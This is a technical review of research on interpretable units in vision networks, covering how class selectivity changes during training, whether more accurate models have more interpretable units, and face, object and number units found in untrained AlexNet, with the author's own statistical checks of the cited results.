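Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a similar early peak with a different measure, the class selectivity index. This index compares a unit's average activation for the class that activates it most with its average for all the other classes. They trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 90 epochs and computed the index for every channel after each epoch. A ResNet-50 has four main modules, each made of several layers.

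Selectivity jumped during the first epoch in all four modules. In the first three, it then fell quickly over three to five epochs and levelled off. In the last module it stayed high, which makes sense because its layers have to separate the classes for the final answer.

Ranadive and colleagues tested whether the network needs these early selective units. They set channels to zero at different points in training, starting with the most selective, and measured the loss of accuracy. In the first and third modules, this reduced accuracy more in the early epochs than later, while the trend in the second module was less clear. In all three modules, removing randomly chosen channels reduced accuracy even more at every stage. Removing selective channels did more damage than removing random ones only in the last module.

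In a second experiment, Ranadive and colleagues prevented the selectivity from forming by adding a penalty on it to the error that training minimizes. The penalty applied to every module except the last. A strong penalty from the start of training made the network clearly less accurate. When the same penalty began at any epoch from 1 to 5, the network did almost as well as an ordinary one, so the damage depended on the first epoch. If they switched the penalty off early, the network partly recovered, but this took more than 20 epochs.

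They conclude that class-selective units in the early and middle layers are left over from a short period in which the network needed them. They argue that the network is close to linear at the start of training, so each layer does little more than form weighted sums of its inputs. Later layers can then pass on whatever class information the early layers pick up, which they speculate gives the network a crude shortcut to the right answer. In support, they found that early and late layers represent images very similarly during the first epochs and much less similarly afterwards.

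Another possible explanation for the result of the penalty experiment is that a strong extra term disrupts the first epoch whatever it penalizes, because the network has not yet learned anything that could withstand it. Rewarding selectivity strongly during the first four epochs also made the network much worse. Ranadive and colleagues take this as a sign that the network normally learns about the right amount of selectivity, but any strong interference at that stage might do similar harm. Testing an equally strong penalty on some unrelated property would help separate the two explanations.

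Whichever is correct, training creates this selectivity and then removes much of it. Units in the middle layers of a fully trained network can therefore have a low index even if training made them selective earlier.

### Why two measures can move in opposite directions

After the first epoch, AlexNet gains object detectors while ResNet-50 loses MIS. Some of this contrast may come from differences in architecture and training data. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalization, which lowered the number of detectors in AlexNet. But the two measures could also diverge within one network, because they depend on different properties of a unit.

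MIS depends on whether the images that activate a unit look alike. A unit might respond to blue early in training and to cars at the end. The blue images resemble one another, so the early MIS is high. Photographs of cars vary in colour, angle and background, so the later MIS may well be lower. Network Dissection gives the opposite result, because the later unit counts as a car detector, whereas blue may cover too many pixels for the early unit to pass the cut-off. If many units change in this way, the number of unique detectors rises while average MIS falls.

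Units that respond to several things have a similar effect. Suppose dogs cover 1% of the pixels and a unit's mask covers 0.5%, all of it on dogs. The unit's IoU for dogs is 0.50. If half of the mask moves to car wheels, that IoU falls to 0.20, which is still five times the cut-off, so the unit still counts as a dog detector. But its most activating images now include both dogs and wheels. A new picture of a dog resembles only some of them, which makes the MIS task harder.

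Some researchers therefore score these properties separately. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one measure of how clearly a unit's examples share a theme and another of whether they contain several distinct meanings. It also proposes measures of how similar concepts are to one another and how redundant a set of concepts is. Redundancy affects the count of unique detectors. If ten units that all match grass come to match ten different objects, the count rises from one to ten, even if each unit becomes harder to predict.

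Class selectivity can diverge from both measures. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful relation between how rarely a unit is active and how well people predict it, so a unit that is nearly silent for all classes but one may not be easy to understand. Conversely, a unit that responds to blue wherever it appears may be easy to predict but only mildly class-selective.

The labels Network Dissection gives to units also depend on its activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues tried marking between 0.25% and 4% of the activations, and more units received general labels, such as colours, at larger fractions. At the usual 0.5%, one unit best matched paintings and another horses, but at larger fractions both best matched the colour brown. Each label is correct for part of the unit's range of activations, so a unit's strongest responses can become better at detecting horses while its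 weaker responses still follow brown.

Scoring the same checkpoints with both Network Dissection and MIS would show how much of the contrast comes from the measures and how much from the networks. Reporting each layer separately would also help, since the AlexNet curve covers only conv5 and the MIS curve averages over units throughout the network.

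## Whether better models have more interpretable units

Comparing finished networks is another way to look for a link between a network's quality and its unit scores. In these comparisons, "better" can mean higher accuracy on the training task, features that are more useful for other tasks, more realistic generated images, or just a larger and newer model.

### Larger architectures

Zhou and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the last convolutional layer of five families of networks, each trained on ImageNet and on Places. ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, which is roughly the order of their accuracy on ImageNet. The counts appear only in plots. Zhou and colleagues suggest that depth helps because later layers can represent more complex things.

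The deeper networks also tend to be wider, which gives them more chances to match a concept. The last convolutional layer has 256 units in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16, 1,024 in GoogLeNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting unique detectors may favour large networks. When they divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first instead of ResNet. But this ratio favours narrow layers, because a wide layer runs out of new concepts to match. Broden has only 1,197 concepts, so the ratio for ResNet-152 can't exceed 0.58. Counting unique detectors in random samples of 256 units from each network would be fairer, but Zhou and colleagues don't report this.

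They did test width in AlexNet. They removed its fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units, and connected each unit's average activation straight to the scene categories. After training on Places365, this network's accuracy was within roughly half a percentage point of the standard one's, but it had many more unique detectors in conv5. Increasing conv5 to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few more unique detectors.

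A network can therefore gain detectors without becoming more accurate, and width may explain much of the ranking of architectures. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of width, because removing the fully connected layers may also have added detectors. When each unit's average activation feeds directly into the output, training may favour units that respond to one thing relevant to a category.

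### Labels and usefulness for other tasks

Networks trained on labels have more detectors than self-supervised ones. Width doesn't explain the difference, because nearly all the networks in that comparison share AlexNet's design. Training on Places365 produced the largest number of unique detectors. Self-supervised training can also produce some object detectors. The network trained to predict sound has some, perhaps because recognizing people and cars helps with its task.

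Object detectors can emerge even when the training labels aren't categories. Zhou and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to supply image features for a captioning program, and many object detectors emerged in its last convolutional layer.

Zhou and colleagues then tested how useful each network's features are for other tasks. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of the last convolutional layer and measured its accuracy on three new image collections, two of scenes and one of objects. Networks with more unique object detectors tended to have higher accuracy, but they give no coefficient for this correlation.

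In the plots, the supervised and self-supervised networks form two separate clusters, and this alone could produce the correlation. In a hypothetical example, half the networks are supervised and average 60 object detectors and 70% accuracy, while the other half are self-supervised and average 10 detectors and 40% accuracy. Within each half, the standard deviations are 10 detectors and 6 percentage points of accuracy, and the two measures are unrelated. The correlation across all the networks is still 0.86. Training with labels may therefore improve accuracy and add object detectors without either causing the other.

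Among the best networks, the ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet produced the most accurate features for some object-centred images, even though the ResNet-152 trained on Places365 had more object detectors. How closely the training data resembled the new task apparently mattered more than the number of detectors.

### Similar networks of different quality

Comparing networks with the same basic design avoids some of these problems. The clearest evidence against a link comes from batch normalization. AlexNet had many fewer detectors with it than without it, but its accuracy was half a percentage point higher. Random variation is unlikely to explain the drop in detectors, because the three repeats of the standard network had similar counts. But the gain in accuracy is tiny, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a large improvement. ResNet and DenseNet also use batch normalization and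 still had the most detectors, so other properties of a network can outweigh the effect of batch normalization.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) found the opposite pattern in *GAN Dissection*. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a second network, which learns to tell these images from photographs. The researchers studied three versions of a GAN trained on pictures of living rooms. Generated images have no labels, so they used a separate network to mark the objects in them and compared the marked regions with the generator's activation maps. They measured realism by how closely the statistics of small patches in the generated images matched those of real photographs. The versions with more realistic images had more units that matched objects.

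Three versions is a small sample, and the measure may favour the better ones. The network that marks the objects presumably works less well on unrealistic images. If it misses a badly drawn sofa, the unit that drew the sofa gets a low IoU, even if that unit reliably draws sofas.

Some evidence for a link among image classifiers comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, in which researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and their colleagues scored units without a list of concepts. They collected the image patches that activate a unit most and used a large vision model, DINOv2, to turn each patch into a vector. A unit's clarity is the average similarity between these vectors:

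$$\text{clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Here n is the number of patches, and the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For a second measure, polysemanticity, a clustering program splits the patches into two groups. The score is one minus the similarity between the groups' combined vectors, so it is high for a unit that responds to two unrelated things. In user studies with more than 218 participants, the computed measures correlated with people's judgments at above 0.74.

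The SemanticLens paper compared the second-to-last layer of several popular networks trained on ImageNet. Smaller and less accurate convolutional networks usually scored lower for interpretability, and so did vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give exact values. Its explanation for the small networks is again width. A narrow layer such as ResNet-18's may have too few units to give each concept its own, so several concepts share a unit.

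One pair of networks avoids this problem. ResNet50v2 is the same size as ResNet50, but its developers trained it more extensively, and it is more accurate. Its units were also clearer and more interpretable overall, and some were more specific. For example, ResNet50 used one mop-like concept to recognize both mops and Komondors, which are dogs with mop-like coats, while ResNet50v2 had a separate concept for the dog. This is the best evidence that a more accurate network can have more interpretable units, but it comes from a single pair, and the difference in training may affect clarity directly rather than through accuracy.

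The same researchers showed that training choices can do this. They trained a VGG-13 eight times with and without dropout, and dropout made units clearer but also more redundant. This fits the AlexNet result, where leaving out dropout reduced the number of object detectors. But dropout made little difference in two ResNets. A penalty that keeps most activations near zero improved all the measures.

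Interpretability can also be linked to accuracy within a single network. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection with labels that combine concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue". For each unit, they computed the network's accuracy on only the inputs that activate it. In a network that classifies scenes, this accuracy tended to be higher for units whose labels matched them well.

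The relationship reversed in a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The units that were easiest to label tended to be active when the network was wrong. Many of them responded to shallow cues, such as a particular word or a large overlap between the sentences. These cues often go with one answer in the training data but don't reliably indicate the meaning, so a unit can be easy to understand because the network has learned a crude rule.

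Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that activate a unit, not what the unit contributes to the answer. A unit that responds to beds may be active mostly on typical bedrooms, which the network would classify correctly without that unit.

### People's predictions for old and new models

For the human-prediction task, Zimmermann and colleagues chose nine networks that vary in size, design and training. They range in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two designs, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each appear in two versions, one trained on about a million ImageNet images and the other trained first on 400 million captioned images. A third ResNet-50 was trained to resist small image changes designed to fool it. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%.

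Zimmermann and colleagues picked 84 units from each network by choosing a layer at random and then a unit within it. People chose the right image about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, scored below GoogLeNet. ImageNet accuracy didn't predict the scores. When people saw synthetic images made to activate a unit strongly, instead of photographs, scores tended to fall as accuracy rose.

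The researchers chose the number of units in advance so they could detect a difference of ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. The study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from scale, but they could have missed a small one.

Its scores may also not be comparable between networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) point out that people can get the answer right by elimination. If the weakly activating examples all show corn and one of the two new images does too, the other is probably correct, and a person can choose it without knowing what the unit responds to.

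Colin and colleagues tested this by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about what activates it. If people relied only on the strongly activating examples, their accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Instead, it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. The original scores were 83% and 80%, so ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer is about 26 points above its own. Colin and colleagues conclude that this reverses the ranking of the two models.

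That reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points over its baseline, and the transformer gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4. Both gained 57% of the possible improvement, so by this calculation they are tied. The experiment shows that 50% is the wrong baseline and that the right one differs between networks. But Colin and colleagues tested only two of the nine networks, so nobody knows whether a correction would reveal an advantage for the more accurate ones.

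### Foundation models and supervised models

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that can't be solved by elimination and used them on six vision transformers. Two of these, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had been trained with category labels. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone.

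The researchers in this study trained a sparse autoencoder on the final representation of each model and scored its latents (the entries of the autoencoder's dictionary) rather than neurons. ViT-S had 3,840 latents, and each of the other models had 7,680. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on each model to recognize the ImageNet classes. Using the same 559 images for every model, they selected the three latents that contributed most to the classifier's prediction for each image. This gave between 545 and 1,305 different latents per model.

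In both tasks, people saw nine images that strongly activate a latent, heatmaps showing where it is active in them, and a synthetic image. In the first task, they clicked on the place in a new image where they expected the latent to be active. The score, called localizability, depends on p, the share of pixels in the new image's heatmap with values no higher than the clicked one. If m is the same share for the heatmap's mean value, the score is

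$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m}, & p < m \\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-m}{1-m}, & p \ge m. \end{cases}$$

With m = 0.6, a click on a pixel with p = 0.9 scores 0.875.

In the second task, people described the latent in their own words. The researchers used a CLIP model to measure plausibility, the similarity between a description and the latent's image patches. They also measured agreement, the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same latent. They collected more than 15,000 responses over both tasks and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The table shows the median scores, with localizability as a percentage.

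| Model | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on every measure. People were most confident about their descriptions for DINOv2, even though it came last in localizability and agreement.

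The size of the gap depends partly on the heatmap method. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a second method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

The score also has a baseline problem. It gives 0.5 to a click on a pixel of average value, but clicks at random positions would score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, where m is the fraction of pixels below the mean. This is 0.5 if m is 0.5 and 0.35 if m is 0.8, as it might be for a latent that is active in one small spot. People also don't click at random. Someone who doesn't understand the explanation may click on the main object, which would score well for a model whose latents respond mostly to main objects. Colin and colleagues report no control in which people click without seeing the explanation.

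Colin and colleagues also compared the scores with each model's performance on three tasks, using rank correlations over the six models. The correlations with the three measures were between −0.48 and −0.60 for ImageNet classification, between −0.54 and −0.77 for dividing a scene into labelled regions, and between −0.12 and 0.12 for judging which regions belong to the same object. None was statistically significant, and they conclude that performance and interpretability are largely independent.

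Six models are too few to support that conclusion. In the paper's test, a correlation had to be stronger than about 0.81, in either direction, to be significant. All six correlations for the first two tasks are negative, so the data are also compatible with a real trade-off. They make a strong positive link unlikely among models of this kind.

Two other properties did correlate with higher scores. One was how much a model's latents concentrate their activity in small parts of the image, which had rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.99 with the three measures. The other was how closely the model matches people on which things are broadly similar. DINOv3, whose training promotes local features, did better than DINOv2 on all three measures. But in their 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested a similar idea on individual units and found no reliable relation between how localized a unit's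 activity is and how well people predict it. A relation that holds across models may not hold across the units within one, and with six models it's hard to separate locality from everything else that distinguishes them.

### Why the results differ

The choice of layer probably explains some of the disagreement. Network Dissection's ranking, the SemanticLens comparison and the 2026 study all cover the end of the network, whereas the 2023 study averages over many layers. In that study's two networks trained on captioned images, later layers were clearly easier for people to predict than earlier ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers more interpretable and early layers less so. An average over all layers would hide such a change.

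This could also explain how ResNet50v2 can have clearer units even though the average Machine Interpretability Score of a ResNet-50 fell during most of its training. That average covers the whole network and uses whole images, whereas SemanticLens scored a single late layer and cropped the images to the part that activates the unit.

A fixed vocabulary can distort comparisons based on Network Dissection, and may well bias them against better networks. Suppose dogs cover 1% of the pixels, one breed covers 0.05%, and a unit's mask covers 0.5%, including every pixel of that breed but no other dogs. The unit's IoU with "dog" is 0.05/1.45, or 0.034, which is too low to count as a dog detector, and Broden may have no label for the breed. If more training makes units more specific, as with the Komondor, some of them may no longer be counted as detectors. But this can't explain why the human studies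 found no benefit, because they don't use a vocabulary.

A network's training task matters in both kinds of study. Broden's object labels come partly from ADE, a collection of annotated scenes, so they may favour networks trained on Places. The 2026 study selected the latents that matter most for ImageNet classes, so it may favour models trained to assign category labels. Colin and colleagues attribute the foundation models' low scores to how developers generally train such models. Repeating the study with latents chosen for another task would show whether ViT-B keeps its lead.

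The sparse autoencoders may have helped the supervised models too. They captured about 71% of the variation in the activations of ViT-S and ViT-B, but 80% to 90% for SigLIP and the two DINO models. The variation they missed in the supervised models may have been the hardest to understand. But they captured almost the same share for ViT-S and ViT-B, which still differed by 5.7 points in localizability, so this can't be the whole explanation.

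The studies also cover different ranges of quality. Network Dissection finds its largest gaps between networks that have learned very little about objects and networks that have learned a lot, such as an untrained AlexNet and one trained on labelled scenes. The human studies compare only good models. Even the weakest model in the 2023 study classified about 60% of ImageNet images correctly, while guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. If unit scores rise steeply early in training and then level off or decline, researchers will find a positive link between quality and interpretability when they include poor networks, but no link or a negative one when they compare only good ones. Training could therefore have produced all of the interpretable units in good models even if the better ones among them don't score higher.

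In the 2026 study, the rank correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48 across six models. Adding a single untrained network could make it positive. If a seventh model came last on both measures, the correlation would rise to about 0.08. An untrained transformer would certainly come last in accuracy, but neither human study included one, so it is unknown whether it would also come last in localizability.

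## Face, object and number units in untrained vision networks

The most detailed studies of single units in untrained vision networks come from neuroscience. Some neurons in monkeys respond mainly to faces, and researchers disagree about whether these neurons need visual experience to develop. Monkeys raised without seeing faces don't develop normal face areas, but adults blind from birth have brain areas that respond to faces and other categories. Researchers can't fully control what an animal has seen, but an untrained network has had no visual experience. Baek and colleagues therefore looked for face units in an untrained AlexNet, which they used as a simplified model of the visual system.

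### Face units in a random AlexNet

Baek and colleagues drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one over the square root of the number of units in the previous layer. They drew the biases, which are constants added to each unit's summed input, in the same way. They then discarded the fully connected layers and recorded the responses of the convolutional layers, mainly conv5.

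The test images were greyscale pictures in six classes: faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. Each class had 260 pictures, and the researchers used 200 of them to select the face units. They placed every object on a background of scrambled texture and matched the classes in brightness, contrast, object size and position. They also made sure that pictures from different classes were about as similar to one another as pictures from the same class.

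A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to any non-face class (p < 0.001, two-sided rank-sum test). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in conv5 met this criterion, with a standard deviation of 63. The table shows the share for each layer. The counts are calculated from AlexNet's standard layer sizes.

| Layer | Share of units that are face-selective | Approximate number |
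|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.008% | 23 |
| conv2 | 0.047% | 88 |
| conv3 | 0.491% | 319 |
| conv4 | 0.534% | 347 |
| conv5 | 0.579% | 250 |

Baek and colleagues count each position on a channel's map as a separate unit because selectivity differs between positions. Each of conv5's 256 channels supplies 169 units. The 250 face units are therefore individual positions, not whole filters, and average about one per channel. No channel supplied a dominant share of them. A study that treated each channel as one unit would probably find few face units or none, because the other 168 positions would outweigh the one that prefers faces.

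### How many face units chance would produce

A single test at p < 0.001 would select about 43 units by chance. Half of these would respond less to faces than to other images, which leaves about 22. But a face unit has to respond more strongly to faces than to each non-face class separately, which is much less likely to happen by chance.

The expected number follows from treating the rank-sum test as a comparison of averages, which is accurate enough with 200 images per class. Express a unit's average response to each class in standard errors. The average for faces then has to exceed each of the others by 3.29 × √2 = 4.65. With k non-face classes and no real preferences, the probability of passing is

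$$P = \int \varphi(f)\,\Phi(f - 4.65)^k\,df,$$

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian distribution and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. The result is about 0.85 in a million for k = 4 and 0.32 in a million for k = 5. (The published criterion doesn't make clear whether scrambled faces count as a non-face class.) The expected number of accidental face units in conv5 is thus 0.04 or 0.01, compared with the 250 that Baek and colleagues found.

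The first layer supports this calculation. Each of its units receives input from a patch of only 11 by 11 pixels, which is hardly enough to distinguish a face from a chair, so most units that pass there should do so by chance. Only 0.008% of the layer's units pass, well below the 0.05% that would pass a single test in the right direction by chance.

Chance therefore explains almost none of the face units in conv5, just as it explains few of the matches in Network Dissection. But a unit can pass the test with only a weak preference for faces. With 200 images per class, the test reaches p = 0.001 when a random face gets a higher response than a random chair in about 60% of pairs, where 50% would mean no preference. This is a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. With 2,000 images per class, 53% of pairs would be enough, so the number of face units would probably rise if the researchers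 used more images.

Baek and colleagues also measured the strength of the preference with a face-selectivity index:

$$\mathrm{FSI} = \frac{\bar R_{face} - \bar R_{nonface}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{face}^2 + \sigma_{nonface}^2)/2}}$$

The face-selectivity index is the difference between a unit's average responses to faces and non-faces, divided by the typical spread of its responses within the two groups. The untrained face units' average index did not differ significantly from that of 158 face neurons recorded in monkeys, although the two distributions differed in shape.

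Using the same kind of test, Baek and colleagues found more units selective for horns than for faces. Their follow-up tests used 772 horn units, 465 face units, 107 flower units, 63 chair units and 7 hand units. If all these units come from one network, as they seem to, it was an unusual one, since 465 face units is more than three standard deviations above the average of 250.

If 43,264 independent units each had a 0.58% chance of being face-selective, the standard deviation in the number of face-selective units across networks would be about 16, not 63. Units in a network share filters and inputs, so they tend to pass or fail the selectivity test together. A baseline from a single random network could easily be off by a quarter.

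### How random filters become selective

An untrained network has learned nothing about faces, so the preference must come from the way its random sums interact with the images. In grey images, random first-layer filters respond mostly to brightness and to coarse differences between light and dark. Three further steps can turn these responses into a preference for faces.

1. The network replaces negative totals with zero. A filter that prefers a light top half to a light bottom half now stays silent for the second, so it distinguishes between simple patterns.
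2. Each unit in the next layer adds up many of these responses over a larger patch, with new random weights. After several layers, every unit responds to its own arbitrary arrangement of light, dark and texture over a large part of the image.
3. Some of these arrangements happen to be more common in one test class than in the others. The selectivity test picks out the units for which this class is faces.

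The last step works because pictures of faces have a similar layout, with dark eyes and a dark mouth on a lighter oval. An arbitrary sum will therefore usually have a slightly different average for faces than for chairs. Let w be a unit's random weights, μ the average of its inputs for a class, and Σ the covariance of those inputs within a class, which describes how they vary together. Before the network removes negative totals, the unit separates faces from class c by

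$$s_c = \frac{w \cdot (\mu_{face} - \mu_c)}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

standard deviations. With random weights, this number is positive as often as negative. A unit passes the test if it is at least about 0.34 for every other class.

Very small differences between classes are enough to produce the observed number of face units. Suppose a unit's average responses to the six classes vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.19 times the unit's spread within a class. The average for faces would then exceed the other five by at least 0.34 times that spread in about 0.6% of units, close to the share in conv5. The real classes are not interchangeable in this way, since horns have a hundred times as many units as hands. But the calculation shows that a few hundred face units can appear without anything remarkable about faces.

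On this account, a class should get more units if its images resemble one another and differ from the rest. Baek and colleagues tested this on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for only 39 of them, including gazanias, a daisy-like flower. For each class, they measured how tightly its responses cluster in conv5 and how far those responses lie from those of other classes. Among the 39 classes, this measure had a correlation of 0.585 with the number of units, so it accounts for about a third of the variation. The classes with the most units also tended to have simple shapes. The remaining 961 of the 1,000 classes had no selective units, which limits what random weights can explain.

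The number of face units was also largely unchanged when Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of the usual value, or drew them from a uniform distribution. The result for spread is less informative than it may seem, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number multiplies its output by that number, apart from the effect of the biases. This hardly changes the ranking of the images, which is all the rank-sum test uses.

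### Faces or a coarse layout

The mechanism suggests that these units respond to a layout of light and dark that faces happen to share. Matching the classes in overall brightness and contrast doesn't remove this layout, so Baek and colleagues also tested scrambled and "texform" faces. Scrambled faces have small patches in the wrong places, which keeps the eyes and mouth but breaks up the whole face. Texform faces keep the texture statistics but lose the overall form. The face units responded much less to both kinds than to intact faces, and no more than they did to other objects.

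This is good evidence that the units are not responding to single features or skin-like texture. The scrambled-face result may partly reflect how the units were selected, if a unit had to prefer faces to scrambled faces to count as a face unit. The texform result doesn't have this problem.

The preference also held for new faces, outside the 200 pictures used to select the units. The researchers tested 50 held-out pictures from their own collection, 16 from earlier monkey experiments, 50 from a public collection and 50 computer-generated ones. The face units responded more to all four sets than to non-faces, and less to upside-down faces than to upright ones.

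None of these controls separates a face from its coarse layout, because scrambling and texform destroy both. Baek and colleagues came closer to testing the difference by constructing images for each unit. They showed the network 2,500 blurred bright and dark spots at random positions, added the spots together in proportion to the unit's response to each, and repeated the process starting from the resulting image. After 100 rounds, the images for face units had a face-like configuration and activated the units more strongly than real faces did.

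A face-like pattern of blurred spots is therefore enough to drive these units. Baek and colleagues take this as a sign that the units are tuned to a prototype face, while a sceptic would call that prototype a blurry template that also fits many non-faces. The two descriptions may not differ much in practice. Measuring how often the units respond to non-faces with a similar layout, such as electrical sockets or the fronts of cars, would show how misleading the label "face unit" is.

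### What a classifier can do with the units

Baek and colleagues also tested whether the face units' responses carry enough information to detect faces. They trained a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups of response patterns, on the units' responses to pictures that were not used to select the units. It then classified other pictures as face or non-face.

The classifier did better with just one face unit than with shuffled responses, but not with just one non-selective unit. With all 465 face units, it did nearly as well as with all 43,264 units in the layer. It also recognized faces at other sizes, positions and orientations, although trained only on standard views.

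The network's weights stayed random throughout, but the classifier learned from labelled examples. The results therefore show that random units carry usable information about faces, not that an untrained network detects faces by itself. The classifier did about as well when Baek and colleagues used only units selective for the other classes, so this information is not confined to face units. A unit that responds most strongly to horns also responds differently to faces and flowers, so the classifier can identify a face from a group of such units even if none of them responds most strongly to faces.

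### What training changes

To see what happens to face units during training, Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet for 90 epochs on three versions of ImageNet. The first had 500 classes that they had checked by eye for recognizable faces. The second was the original, which contains faces but has no face class. The third was the original plus a class made up of the face images from their own study. Dividing the totals they report by the ten networks in each group gives these averages:

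| Training images | Face units per network | Selectivity index compared with untrained |
|---|---|---|
| none | 427 | – |
| ImageNet without recognizable faces | 245 | lower |
| original ImageNet | 356 | lower |
| ImageNet with a face class | 359 | higher |

The untrained networks averaged more face units here than the 250 in the main experiment, and the article doesn't explain the difference. Within this experiment, though, all three kinds of training reduced the number of face units. Selectivity rose only in the networks that had learned faces as a class. These networks also detected faces better than the untrained ones did, while networks trained without faces detected them worse.

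Baek and colleagues conclude that training on faces sharpens strongly tuned units and prunes weakly tuned ones. The totals fit this conclusion, but the researchers compared groups of units rather than following individual ones, so the face units in a trained network may not be the ones it started with. Some of the sharpening may also be specific to the test, because the faces used in training came from the same collection the researchers used to measure selectivity.

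The ordinary ImageNet networks matter most for judging interpretable units. The untrained networks had more face units than the 356 found in a trained AlexNet, and their face units were more selective. The number of face units that pass this test is therefore not evidence of what training on ImageNet does for this network, even though ImageNet contains many people.

### Objects seen from different angles

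A unit that responds to one view of an object may be matching a fixed pattern of light and dark, but that explanation is less convincing if the unit still responds when the object turns. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, tested for such responses using computer models of nine kinds of object, mostly furniture. They again gave AlexNet Gaussian random weights and counted every position in conv5 as a unit. They also matched the brightness of objects and backgrounds.

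The units were distributed very unevenly across kinds of object. An average network had 565 units selective for toilets, 339 for sofas and 294 for monitors. The other six kinds, including beds, chairs and tables, averaged 32. As with the ImageNet classes, kinds of object whose responses formed tighter clusters had more units.

Cheon and colleagues then rotated the objects and recorded the responses to 13 views, from 90 degrees on one side to 90 degrees on the other. The toilet units still preferred toilets at 45 degrees from the front but not at 90. On average, they kept their preference over a range of about 105 degrees. This was wider than the range over which the rotated pictures correlated with the front view, so pixel similarity doesn't fully explain the preference.

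Individual units varied widely around this average. An untrained conv5 had about 504 toilet units that preferred one view and only about 96 that Cheon and colleagues classed as responding equally to all of them. The test for this second group was also weak. A unit counted as viewpoint-invariant if an analysis of 50 images for each of five views found no significant difference between the views. With more images, the analysis would detect smaller differences, and some of the 96 units would probably no longer qualify.

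Cheon and colleagues propose an explanation that extends the mechanism of random sums by one layer. Conv4 already contains units that prefer toilets from a particular angle. A conv5 unit that happens to put strong weights on several units with the same preferred angle will prefer that angle too, while one whose weights are spread evenly over units with different preferred angles will respond to all those angles. The researchers found this pattern in the connections between the two layers. They also found that a mixture of the preferred images of angle-specific units closely resembled the preferred image of an invariant unit.

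Random weights are enough to explain the pattern of connections, because they produce all kinds of combinations. By selecting units that respond to toilets, the researchers also selected units whose weights favour toilet-preferring inputs. This is evidence for the mechanism and explains why tolerance to viewpoint is not by itself a sign of learning.

### Number units

Some neurons in monkeys respond most to a particular number of items, whatever the items look like. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, reported similar units in a network trained only to recognize objects. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the network as having eight convolutional layers and being trained on ImageNet. The test images showed 16 different numbers of dots, from 1 to 30.

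Changing the number of dots normally changes other properties too, such as the total bright area, so Nasr and colleagues used three sets of images. The first had dots of random size and spacing. The second kept the total area and density of the dots constant. The third used various shapes and kept the area of the convex hull, the smallest outline around all the items, constant. Each set had seven images for each number, making 336 images in all.

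They analysed each unit's responses with a two-way analysis of variance, which separates the effects of number, image set and their interaction. A unit counted as number-selective if number had a significant effect (p < 0.01) but image set and the interaction did not. In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of the 37,632 units (9.6%) were number-selective. Each position again counts as a unit.

If no unit responded to anything in the images, about 1% would pass the first part of this test by chance, and 99% of those would pass each of the other two. So 0.98% of units, or about 370, would pass all three parts. Nearly ten times as many units passed in the network, so false positives of this kind can't explain the result.

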